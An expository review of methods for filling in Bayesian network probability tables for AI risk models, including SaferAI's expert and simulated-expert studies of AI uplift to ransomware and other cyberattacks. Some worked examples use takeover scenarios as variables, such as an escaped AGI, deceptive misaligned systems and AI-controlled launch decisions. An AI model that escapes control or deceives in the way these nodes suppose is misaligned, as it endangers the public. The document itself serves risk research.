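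Experts also write down their reasons, and in the pilot one participant's reasons revealed a mistake that readers might have missed from the numbers alone. The participant's final estimate was 45% for a model whose hardest task had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes, but only 40% for a model whose hardest task had taken 123 minutes. The participant explained that the second task was tedious and needed less creativity, so the first model might be more useful to criminals. That may be a fair comparison of the tasks, but the question was about the models, and the second model was supposed to be able to do easier tasks as well.

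### A pilot on one step of an attack

The pilot covered one entry, the chance that the criminals successfully develop and deploy malware given that their fraudulent emails have got them into the company's systems. For criminals without a language model, the chance was 25%, which came from professional forecasters in another study. Participants estimated how much it would rise at each of five levels of model ability. Each level corresponded to a task from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to complete these tasks.

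Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven stayed to the end of the two-hour online workshop. They later excluded two participants who had misread the question. For each task, participants had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. The combined estimates were 30–35% for the language models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

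Participants worked in two groups, and the discussions seem to have helped correct misunderstandings. For the easiest task, one person first estimated 75%, while the other six gave estimates between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, all seven estimates were between 25.5% and 30%.

On harder tasks, the discussions brought people in the same group together but moved the groups apart. These are the individual estimates for a task that had taken the fastest human team about four hours:

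| Group | First estimate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60% |
| A | 40% | 55% |
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 35% | 33% |
| B | 32% | 33% |

The gap between the group averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of ability in real malware development, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to get the most out of a language model. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have seen near agreement on 60% or on 33%, and might have mistaken it for accuracy. With five people, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the discussions and how much from who was in which group. Mixing the groups for a second discussion would at least have exposed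 each side to the other's argument.

The pilot also cannot show how strongly the 25% influenced the answers. People's estimates tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. But estimates close to 25% may have been right here, because the easiest task probably adds little to what criminals can already do. To separate the two explanations, the organisers would have to give participants different starting figures and compare their estimates of the increase.

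SaferAI did try something similar with one expert who reviewed starting figures. Murray and colleagues gave this reviewer twelve probabilities with reasons, but had falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three, and Murray and colleagues take this as a demonstration that the process works. It shows that this reviewer was not approving everything. But one person and three false numbers are not much evidence, and a reviewer who catches large errors may still be drawn towards a moderately wrong figure.

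### Nine experts and fifty estimates

For the full study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts worked on one of SaferAI's nine networks, in which a criminal group attacks small businesses with ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The model had ten factors to estimate, each at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to make about 50 estimates. With IDEA's four-part question, each expert had to give about 200 numbers in each of two rounds, plus written reasons.

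Few people can do this well in one sitting, so the experts worked in their own time over several weeks and met online for a discussion between rounds. Superforecasters led the discussion and questioned the experts' reasons. The experts also received advice on forecasting and simple exercises in judging their own uncertainty. The same people estimated every factor, since thinking about one step of an attack often helps with another.

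To reduce the work further, SaferAI did not ask about any factor that already had a probability of at least 85% without AI. Raising a single step from 85% to 100% would make a successful attack at most 18% more likely, so leaving out one such step has little effect on the estimate. But the increases multiply across steps. If an attack had three steps at 85% and AI made all of them certain, success would become 63% more likely, and the model would include none of that increase.

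The results raise doubts about how well experts judge their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues reasoned that someone whose best guess is far from the group's average should be less sure of it and give a wider range. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the average. A correlation of 1 means that the expert's ranges always widen as their best guesses get further from the average, and 0 means no such tendency. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

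An expert can score low without being overconfident. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, the whole group could be wrong, and an expert with better information has good reason to give a narrow range far from everyone else's. If harder benchmark tasks lead to both wider ranges and more disagreement, an expert could also score well without ever considering what the others think, so a high score does not prove good judgement.

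The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One likely reason is that a probability cannot go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. A network made up only of probabilities, like Pilditch's, is not necessarily more reliable, because a gap of a few percentage points between small probabilities can change the result enormously. Two experts who give 0.1% and 2% for the same step differ by less than two points, but their final estimates differ by a factor of 20.

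Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value one third of the stated baseline for the same factor, which implies that access to AI would make the criminals much less effective. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the baseline. The expert may instead have thought the baseline was wrong, in which case the answer was sensible but cannot be used to measure the effect of AI. Asking every expert for their own baseline first would distinguish between these explanations. Another expert gave the same estimate at all five levels of ability for one factor. That expert may have been tired, or may have concluded that AI makes no difference to that step.

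The choice of benchmark mattered too. Estimates for some factors were based on Cybench and others on BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws that companies have paid people to find. Estimates rose more steeply from the easiest task to the hardest with BountyBench than with Cybench. BountyBench may be a better guide to real attacks, or its five tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty.

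### Who can answer

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 specialists considered expert judgement valuable but slow, expensive and prone to bias, and thought it needed an experienced facilitator. Their main concern was that useful estimates require people who know both the field in question and how AI is developing, and few people know both. SaferAI's experience supports this, as about four out of five of the experts it approached for the full study did not take part. Murray and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for biological weapons, because biology has less in common with AI than cybersecurity does.

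One alternative is to ask people who are good at forecasting in general. Some workshop participants thought superforecasters could match specialists on certain questions, but others doubted this would extend to highly technical ones, such as how much a particular AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. SaferAI's studies use both groups, with forecasters supplying a baseline or leading the discussion and specialists making the estimates about AI. Workshop participants also considered using language models in place of human experts.

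Adding more experts might not settle the disagreement in the pilot. Groups A and B had the same information about what the language model could do, but disagreed about what it meant for real attacks. Jackson and colleagues think risk modellers rely on expert judgement partly because evaluations don't measure the inputs to risk models, and warn that subjective estimates can hide this lack of evidence. After the pilot, Murray and colleagues concluded that building more hacking puzzles would not help. They recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a realistic task with and without AI. Experts would then have to judge only how much the people and defences in the experiment differ from those in a real attack.

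## Replacing large tables with fewer judgements

If a true-or-false proposition has n true-or-false parents, its table has 2^n rows, and each row needs an estimate. Six parents therefore require 64 estimates, more than the roughly 50 that each of SaferAI's experts made over several weeks. Druzdzel notes in the lecture slides *"Canonical" Models* that nodes with 10 to 15 parents are not uncommon, and their tables need between 1,024 and 32,768 estimates. At 200 estimates an hour, the fastest pace of the oncologists in van der Gaag's study, an expert would need 164 hours to fill in the largest.

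Tables also grow when variables have more states. The textbook chapter *Building and Eliciting Node Probability Tables* gives the example of the water level at the end of a day, which depends on the level at the start and on the rainfall. The table has 36 cells with three water levels and four amounts of rain, and 1,250 with five water levels, ten amounts of rain and another parent with five states.

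Modellers choose a rule for how the parent variables combine so that experts don't have to estimate every row of a large table. Experts supply a few numbers, and a computer uses the rule to fill in the table. But the rule is an assumption about how the variables combine in reality, and a wrong one can put errors into hundreds of rows that no expert has looked at.

### AND and OR gates

An AND gate makes the child true only if all its parents are true, so its table needs no estimates. Pilditch's table for sufficient power is an AND gate, and the steps of an attack in the models by Murray and colleagues combine in the same way. An OR gate makes the child true if at least one parent is true:

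P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction is necessary because P(A) and P(B) both include the cases where A and B are both true. If A and B are independent, the formula becomes P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). In the earlier example, two laboratories each have a 50% chance of starting an AGI project, so this formula gives a 75% chance that at least one starts. The correct answer is 59%, because their shared incentive raises the chance that both start to 41%. The error comes from using the shorter formula by hand. The gate does not assume independence, so a network that includes the shared incentive gives the correct answer.

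For unlikely events, dependence matters less for OR than for AND. If two kinds of catastrophe each have a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one is 19% if they are independent, and between 10% and 20% however they are related. The chance of both is 1% if they are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they are not.

An OR gate gives the wrong answer when people can try only one of the alternatives. Imagine criminals who could break into a company with a fraudulent email, a stolen password or a software flaw, but who have time for only one attempt. Let the chances of success be 30%, 20% and 10% (invented figures). Then

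P(success) = sum, over all methods, of P(they choose it) × P(it works)

Their chance of success is 20% if they choose a method at random and 30% if they always use email. An OR gate would give 1 − 70% × 80% × 90% ≈ 50%, because it assumes they can try all three. That figure would be right only if they knew in advance which method would work on this company. An AI system that is good at studying targets could therefore raise their chance from 30% to as much as 50% without improving any of the methods. A modeller who asks experts only how much AI improves each method would miss this effect.

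### Noisy-OR

Few causes in AI risk guarantee their effect. The noisy-OR rule gives each cause i a probability pi of producing the effect by itself. It also has a leak, which is the probability that something outside the network produces the effect. The effect is absent only if the leak and every active cause all fail to produce it, so

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × product, over all active causes, of (1 − pi)

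Here is an example with three routes to an AI catastrophe and invented numbers. An AGI that escapes human control causes a catastrophe with probability 20%, terrorists who obtain a powerful AI system with 10%, and nuclear powers that let AI make launch decisions with 5%. The leak is 10%. These four numbers fill all eight rows:

| Escaped AGI? | Terrorists with AI? | AI launch decisions? | P(catastrophe) |
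|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | No | 28% |
| No | Yes | No | 19% |
| No | No | Yes | 14.5% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 35.2% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 23.1% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 38.4% |

For example, the last row is 1 − 90% × 80% × 90% × 95% = 38.4%. Ten causes would need 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

Druzdzel lists three conditions for using the rule. Each cause must be able to produce the effect without the others, the causes must work through independent mechanisms, and any causes outside the network must be independent of those in it. The three routes above meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the success of all three may depend on how competent the government is. If causes tend to fail together, noisy-OR overestimates the chance that at least one succeeds.

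The error is much larger for causes that work only in combination. Suppose terrorists have a 5% chance of carrying out a biological attack if AI helps them only to design a pathogen, and a 5% chance if it helps them only to produce one. Noisy-OR gives about 10% if AI helps with both, even if the true figure is 60%.

Noisy-OR therefore works best for combining separate routes to the same outcome. A modeller could use it to add routes that Pilditch's network leaves out, such as an obedient AGI controlled by someone who wants to do harm.

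Few tables in other fields fit the rule well. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, review a test of noisy-MAX, a version for variables with more than two states. It fitted up to half of the tables well in two of the three networks examined. They also describe a network for detecting swine fever, where noisy-OR reduced the number of probabilities by only 26%, from 470 to 348. Diagnosis should suit the rule, since different diseases often cause the same symptom separately.

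### Two questions about the same cause

When there is a leak, modellers can ask about the strength of a cause in two ways, named after the researchers Díez and Henrion. Díez's question is how likely a catastrophe is if an AGI escapes control and no other cause is present, whether or not it is in the network. Henrion's question excludes only the other causes in the network and leaves the rest of the world as it is. In the example above, an expert with consistent views would answer 20% to Díez's question and 28% to Henrion's. The conversion is

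Díez's number = (Henrion's number − leak) / (1 − leak) = (28% − 10%) / 90% = 20%

If a modeller puts the answers to Henrion's question (28%, 19% and 14.5%) into the noisy-OR formula without converting them, the leak is counted four times instead of once, and the risk with all three causes present comes out at 55% instead of 38.4%. If the modeller instead converts answers to Díez's question, which need no conversion, the risk comes out at 16%. The converted figures also imply that letting AI make launch decisions prevents catastrophes, because the answer for that cause, 5%, is below the leak. An answer below the leak therefore suggests that the expert has answered Díez's question.

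Henrion's question looks easier to answer because Díez's is about a world without other dangers, which nobody has experienced. But people may answer Díez's question even when asked Henrion's, much as Fernbach and Darlow's participants ignored alternative causes.

In a 2004 experiment by Zagorecki and Druzdzel, people gave more accurate probabilities when they estimated the numbers for a noisy-OR rule than when they filled in the whole table. Here too, Díez's question seemed to work better than Henrion's. The comparison assumed that the true relation was a noisy-OR, so it suggests that people can supply the numbers when the rule is right, but it cannot measure how much accuracy they lose when the rule is wrong.

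### Adding safeguards

Noisy-OR cannot represent a safeguard, meaning something that makes the effect less likely. Maaskant and Druzdzel (2008), in *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences*, propose a DeMorgan gate, which can. It combines the causes with noisy-OR, then multiplies the result by (1 − d) for each active safeguard, where d is the share of cases the safeguard prevents. To find d, experts estimate the probability of the effect with and without the safeguard. For example, if an international agency with the power to shut down AI systems would reduce the risk posed by an escaped AGI from 28% to 14%, d is 1 − 14/28 = 50%. With all three causes active, the agency would reduce the risk from 38.4% to 19.2%.

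This assumes that the agency is equally effective against every route to catastrophe, including those in the leak. That is unlikely, because an agency that can switch off a data centre may have no authority over nuclear weapons. A modeller could give each route its own safeguards before combining the routes.

Maaskant and Druzdzel tested the gate with 24 students, who each had 160 attempts at a computer game to find which combinations of four on/off inputs led to success. Afterwards, the students estimated the chance of success for each of the 16 combinations. They also classified each input as helpful or harmful, estimated its strength, and estimated the leak. The average error, relative to the results the students had seen, was 0.238 for the gate and 0.257 for the full table, a difference that could be due to chance.

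The students' five numerical estimates produced a table about as accurate as the one from their sixteen, although the game followed a DeMorgan gate, which gave the method an advantage. For ten parents, Maaskant and Druzdzel count 21 questions for the gate and 1,024 for the full table. They excluded one student who had apparently confused helpful inputs with harmful ones. That is a serious risk with any such rule, because one mistake about the direction of an influence affects half the rows.

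### Ranked nodes

Many variables in AI risk have ordered states, such as the "low", "high" and "intolerable" that Jackson and colleagues propose for the risk of cyberattacks. In 2007, Fenton, Neil and Caballero developed the ranked nodes method for such variables. Laitila and Virtanen (2022), in *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks*, explain the method and add a procedure for choosing its numbers.

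The method places each variable's states on a scale from 0 to 1. With five states, "very low" covers 0 to 0.2, "low" covers 0.2 to 0.4, and so on. The modeller then chooses one of four rules for combining the parent values: a weighted average, a version that leans towards the lowest parent values, a version that leans towards the highest, or a mixture of the lowest and the highest. The result is the centre of a bell curve, and the share of the curve within each state's range is that state's probability.

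Suppose that an AI system's usefulness to hackers depends on its skill at coding (very high, 0.9), planning (very low, 0.1) and avoiding detection (medium, 0.5). With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the weighted average is 0.58, which is "medium". But poor planning might ruin an attack however good the code is. A mixture with 80% of the weight on the lowest parent and 20% on the highest gives 0.26, which is "low". If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, the probabilities are about 27% for "very low", 65% for "low" and 8% for "medium". (This simplified calculation puts each parent at the middle of its range, whereas the full method averages over the range.)

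With three parents and five states for every variable, a full table needs 500 probabilities. The ranked nodes method usually needs four numbers: a weight for each of the three parents and the width of the curve.

Modellers have often found these numbers by trial and error. In Laitila and Virtanen's procedure, experts instead judge extreme cases, in which one parent is at its worst and the others at their best, or the reverse. For each case, they name the two most likely states of the child. A computer works out which rules and weights fit all the answers, and the experts then choose among those weights by looking at the probabilities that the weights produce.

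Laitila and Virtanen's example is an employee whose success depends on skill, concentration and how easy the task is. The expert expects medium success if only skill is very poor, and low success if only skill is very good. A weighted average would have to give skill a weight of 38–50% to match the first judgement and 14–25% to match the second. No single weight fits both, so the computer can reject that rule without the expert needing to know anything about the rules.

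The method's main limitation for AI risk is that the two most likely states in any row are always adjacent. It therefore cannot represent a system that will probably do either very little harm or extreme harm.

The evidence for ranked nodes is mostly about effort and consistency. Laitila and Virtanen cite a case study by the method's inventors on the reliability of electronic components. Experts who filled in the probability table by hand found the work laborious and contradicted themselves, while ranked nodes gave a consistent table with much less effort.

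### Interpolating between the best and worst rows

Another approach is to ask experts for the two most extreme rows and calculate the rest. Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021), in *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*, test one such method, InterBeta. Experts describe the child when every parent is in its best state and when every parent is in its worst. They then name the most important parent and rate the importance of each of the others relative to it.

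For a true-or-false child, a simple version of InterBeta interpolates between the probabilities in the two extreme rows, where the parents are all good or all poor. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of stopping an attack if its email filters, staff training and software updates are all good, and a 10% chance if they are all poor. Training is 80% as important as filters, and updates are 20% as important as filters, so filters, training and updates get 50%, 40% and 10% of the total weight. If only training is poor, the other two have 60% of the weight, and the chance of stopping the attack is 10% + 60% × (90% − 10%) = 58%. For a child with several ordered states, InterBeta fits a beta distribution, a curve defined by two numbers, to each extreme row and interpolates those two numbers instead of the probabilities.

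Barons and colleagues compared tables interpolated by InterBeta with tables that experts had filled in completely. Five experts had estimated households' access to food and ten had estimated the abundance of honey bees. The interpolated tables were close to the originals. For the experts' average bee table, giving each parent its own weight reduced the difference from 0.024 to 0.003, on a measure where zero means the tables are identical.

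But they calculated the inputs from the completed tables. The results show that a few numbers can reproduce what experts believe, but not whether experts could supply the right numbers themselves. The same is true of the comparison by Blomaard and colleagues, who used a computer to find the best inputs for InterBeta, ranked nodes and another interpolation method. They tested the methods on simulated tables and on experts' tables about bees, food and polar bears. InterBeta with a weight for each parent performed best.

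### When causes interact

InterBeta's parent weights cannot represent a parent that changes the effect of the other parents. Barons and colleagues give the example of a switch that reverses the influence of all the others. The incentive table in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* has a similar switch, because the AGI's dangers reduce the incentive to build it only if the implementer can see them.

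The visible dangers also interact with each other. In Pilditch's table, any one of them reduces the incentive from 80% to 70%, a loss of one eighth. A DeMorgan gate would remove an eighth of what remained for each further danger, giving 61% for two and 54% for three. The 61% is close to Pilditch's 60% for an AGI that is misaligned and powerful but controllable. For one that is misaligned and uncontrollable, however, Pilditch gives 1%, because each of those dangers makes the other much worse. Using the gate's 54% for an AGI with all three dangers would raise the 2070 risk from 1.58% to 2.5%.

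Interpolation does no better. With equal weights for the three dangers, it matches the 80% for an AGI with no visible dangers and the 1% for an AGI with all three visible, but it gives 54% instead of 70% when only one is visible.

A modeller can still save work on this table without assuming that the causes act separately. The eight rows where the AGI is opaque already amount to one judgement. The two rows where it is visibly both misaligned and uncontrollable also need only one, since its power then makes no difference. The remaining six rows need one judgement each, so eight judgements replace sixteen without changing any entry.

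For larger tables, the modeller can group parents under intermediate propositions. A single table for ten true-or-false parents needs 1,024 rows. If five of the parents determine whether an attacker is capable and the other five determine whether the target is vulnerable, the modeller needs only two tables of 32 rows and one of four. This works only if the reason the target is vulnerable makes no further difference to the attack.

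Experts can also correct individual rows after a computer has filled in the table, but they may not. Barons and colleagues describe an earlier project by Hassall and colleagues in which users mostly accepted the computed numbers because they were short of time or unsure of their own views. A safer approach is for the modeller to pick out the rows where causes might interact and ask experts about those before showing them any computed figures.

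## Using language models to fill the tables

A modeller who cannot find enough experts can use a language model to estimate the table entries, or to extract a network and its probabilities from a written argument. Estimates should be accurate, but extracted probabilities should match what the argument's author believes, even if the author is wrong.

### A test on eighty published networks

*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates with the tables of 80 published networks from fields such as medicine, engineering and business. Nafar and colleagues gave each model a network's structure, with short descriptions of the variables, and asked it to fill in every table. In one version, the model gave a whole row at once. In the other, it estimated each state of a variable in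 a separate query, explaining its reasoning before giving a number. Nafar and colleagues then scaled these separate answers to add up to 100%. If a model gave 60% for "cancer" and 20% for "no cancer", the entries became 75% and 25%, which hides that the two answers contradict each other.

They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

sum, over all states, of P × log(P / Q)

Here P is the published probability and Q is the model's estimate. The result is zero if the two match, and it is large when the estimate is confident and wrong. If the published probability of a true-or-false proposition is 20%, an estimate of 1% gives a result more than twice as large as an estimate of 50%, although 1% is closer to 20%.

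The strongest baseline gave every state in a row the same probability. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all beat it. When Nafar and colleagues swapped the variables' names at random, these models did little better than random numbers, so they were using what the variables meant. For seven of the eight models tested, asking for each probability separately gave better results than asking for a whole row at once. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. The worst method used the probability a model assigned to "True" as its next word, which measures uncertainty about wording more than about the world.

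A modeller who has some data can combine it with the model's estimate:

entry = (α × q + c) / (α + n)

In this formula, q is the model's estimate, n is the number of recorded cases that fit the row, c is the number of those cases in which the child was true, and α is the number of cases the estimate counts for. Suppose a model estimates that 20% of employees will open a certain kind of fraudulent email, and that four out of five employees in a trial opened it. With α = 10, the entry is (2 + 4) / 15 = 40%.

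With three cases per network, this combination came closer to the published tables than either the language model alone or 30 cases alone. It still helped with 1,000 cases, because unusual combinations of parents rarely appear in data. With 10,000, the data alone came closer than the combination. Nafar and colleagues generated the cases from the published tables, so they were cleaner than real records.

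Most rows in Pilditch's network have no cases, so the formula returns the language model's estimate. Beating equal probabilities is also a weak test, and Nafar and colleagues warn that it does not qualify a model for safety-critical work. Some of the networks may have been in the models' training data. Among the networks whose variables had four or five states, the models failed to beat the baselines only on the one about dust explosions in factories, which is the closest of these to a catastrophe model.

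### Simulated expert panels

SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine cyberattack networks, but its human panel worked on only one of them. To cover all nine, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Each simulated expert broke a benchmark task into steps, judged how hard the steps were, made a first estimate, considered the range around it and then gave a final answer. They used only one round because a second had made little difference in early trials.

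On the ransomware network that the human panel had also worked on, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and always within 15%. Both groups started from the same figures for attacks without AI, which makes this agreement less impressive, because two panels that barely adjusted those figures would also agree.

For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. These gaps compound because the expected damage is the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. If one panel's figures for three of these factors are half of another's and the fourth is the same, its total is one eighth as large. In the full model, the increase in damage due to AI was in some cases more than ten times larger with the human estimates than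 with the simulated ones.

The simulated experts also differed less from each other than the human experts did. They sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder benchmark task, although the prompt stated that an AI system able to do the harder task could do all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have been judging how relevant each task was to the attack, or may have ranked the tasks' difficulty better than SaferAI had. They also point out that the human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have led them to give estimates that rose steadily with difficulty.

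Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated both of SaferAI's studies with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz was also a co-author of SaferAI's report.) Each panel had five simulated experts and two rounds, with a language model as mediator summarising the first round. In the pilot study on malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of human group A by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. In the ransomware study, the simulated panels again came close to the human experts on probabilities. But these are the median final estimates of two quantities for an AI system that can do the hardest benchmark task:

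| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Murray and colleagues concluded from their own comparison that simulated experts may systematically underestimate the total risk. The estimates from Claude Opus 4.1 suggest that this depends on which model is used. Both models' written reasons included the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so those reasons do not explain why one model's estimate of the number of attackers was so much higher.

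Five personas are also a poor substitute for five people. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by disagreement between models. A modeller who relied only on the final spread within one panel would be far too confident.

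They also tested the panels on questions with known answers, by hiding one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asking for an estimate based on the other agents' results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for using the average of the other agents. Three open models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick) also beat the average. However, the ranges the simulated experts gave contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The biggest error on one benchmark was for an agent that outperformed every agent the panel had seen, and estimates about future AI systems require the same kind of extrapolation.

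### A condition that most of the panel missed

A simulated panel can confuse a conditional quantity with an unconditional one, as happened with one question in the ransomware study. The worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the average payment among them is $550,000. SaferAI wanted to know how AI would change the average among victims who pay, but the question was worded as the average ransom across all successful attacks. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel therefore started from 30% × $550,000 = $165,000, while the human experts all started from the average among victims who pay. If a modeller mistook the $165,000 for that average and multiplied it by the payment rate again, they would get an average ransom of $49,500 across all successful attacks.

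The discussion round, which is meant to clear up such misunderstandings, made this one worse. The only simulated expert on the Claude Opus 4.1 panel who had used the conditional amount initially estimated $575,000. After seeing a summary with the panel's average of $254,000, it called itself an outlier and lowered its estimate to $275,000. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and explained that the others had probably mixed in the chance of payment.

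Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning traces, the working a model produces before its answer. The $165,000 never appeared in the written reasons from Claude Opus 4.1. After they reworded the question to state the condition, all ten simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000. Repeating the whole study with GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took 11 minutes, so a modeller can try several wordings of every question and look into any answer that changes.

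### Contradictions between answers

The entries in a conditional probability table cannot contradict one another as long as each row adds up to 100%, because any such entries define a valid network. To find contradictions, a modeller has to ask for a probability that the entries already imply. For example, Pilditch's figures for misaligned goals and system blindness imply a 68% chance that a viable design has misaligned goals. If a language model supplies the same figures but answers 50% when asked for that chance directly, at least one of its answers is wrong.

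*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies this check to medical diagnosis, comparing a model's stated probability that a patient has a condition with the probability implied by its conditional estimates. Models whose decisions matched their stated beliefs did not necessarily pass, so a model can act consistently with a probability that conflicts with its other estimates.

Language models contradict themselves much more often when they answer related questions in separate conversations than in a single one. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B about future events and checked whether the answers followed rules such as that a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. For almost every combination of model and rule, answers from separate conversations broke the rule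 in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

This seems to favour filling in a whole table in one conversation, but a model can reach consistency by fitting its later answers to a bad first one. Nafar and colleagues got more accurate rows by asking about each state separately, though with older models. A modeller could collect the answers separately and then have a model reconcile them. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, did this with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise all the forecasts. Inconsistency fell by 82–90%, and the Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) improved by 9.3%.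 Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values removed every contradiction but improved the score by only 2.8%.

The same probably applies to SaferAI's falling estimates. Forcing them to rise with task difficulty would remove the contradiction without showing which estimate was wrong. But Yuan and colleagues did not test conditional probabilities. They also trained their model on questions with known outcomes, and no such outcomes exist for questions about an AI catastrophe.

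Language models are now much better at calculating with probabilities than at keeping separate answers consistent. Filbry and colleagues found that when a problem had an exact formula, recent reasoning models could update the probabilities they were given almost exactly. On a harder problem that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the simulation's results, but it matched the correct answer once it could run code. Ordinary software does the calculation in a Bayesian network anyway, so the language model's judgement matters more than its arithmetic.

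### Extracting a network from a text

The MTAIR team drew its map of AI risk arguments by hand. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes a system called AMTAIR that uses GPT-4 and Claude to speed up this work. A language model first reads a text and lists its propositions, with the causes of each indented beneath it. A person can correct this structure before the model adds numbers. Software then writes a question for every probability the network needs, and a language model answers each one. Finally, the software builds the network and draws an interactive diagram.

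Meyer tells the model to reveal the author's own view in the structure, without improving on it, but to "estimate" the probabilities. The prompt in the chapter *AMTAIR* includes the questions and the structure but not the original text. Unless that text is still in the conversation, the model must rely on what it learned in training or on its own judgement.

Meyer's simplest test was a three-sentence text about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. The text contains no numbers and says only that people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. The system turned "usually" into a 1% chance that the sprinkler runs in the rain, though 10% would fit the word just as well. It also gave unconditional probabilities of 32% for wet grass and 45% for the sprinkler. The conditional entries imply 45% for the grass and 32% for the sprinkler, so the system seems to have swapped the two. The diagram labels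 each proposition with its stated unconditional probability, so a user would see the wrong figures.

To see how much extractions vary, Meyer had two people independently extract networks from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. The two networks had nearly the same structure, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, including the chance of nuclear conflict given compromised political decision-making. The paper says that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", which Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could translate as anything from 40% to 70%. The phrase could equally mean 5%, because "may" only rules out zero.

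This measures how much people differ and does not show how well the system works. Meyer reports that AMTAIR's probabilities for Carlsmith's argument fell within the range of the human readings, but gives no figures and leaves thorough validation to future work. Language models can also give different answers on repeated runs, and Meyer does not report how much AMTAIR's networks changed from run to run. The system's clear advantage is speed. It processed the Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen paper in under two minutes, while each person needed four to six hours.

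### Whose numbers are they?

Carlsmith's argument has six premises with one probability each. AMTAIR turned it into a network of 23 propositions and 29 arrows, which produced more than 100 probability questions. Many of these overlap, since there are separate questions for "true" and "false", but Carlsmith's six probabilities cover only a few of the rest. Meyer says the language model used Carlsmith's estimates where it could and inferred reasonable values elsewhere. The published excerpts don't show which values came from Carlsmith and which were inferred.

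The 95% chance of catastrophe given human disempowerment is Carlsmith's own estimate. The excerpt also gives 20.8% as the unconditional probability of disempowerment, but that is the product of the probabilities of only the first three premises. Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment is 5.4%. This error makes the excerpt's figures inconsistent, because 95% × 20.8% is almost 20%, while the excerpt gives the unconditional risk of catastrophe as 5%.

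The language model probably generated the entries for deploying a potentially misaligned system without a source. They range from 30%, with weak incentives and no deception by the AI, to 90%, with strong incentives and deception, and the excerpt gives an unconditional probability of 70%. None of these numbers appears among Carlsmith's premises. A check for contradictions would not reveal the problem, because the numbers are consistent with each other. If strong incentives have a probability of 80%, as Carlsmith estimates, and deception has an independent probability of 22%, the entries give exactly 70%.

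Later in the chapter, Meyer uses the 70% to illustrate how the system could evaluate a policy. Meyer now treats it as the probability of deployment *given* that a system is misaligned, and attributes it to Carlsmith's original model. In the example, mandatory safety certification lowers this probability to 10–20%, which lowers the existential risk from about 5% to about 1.2%. The result depends on a number that Carlsmith did not supply, though a reader would take it as what Carlsmith's argument implies about certification.

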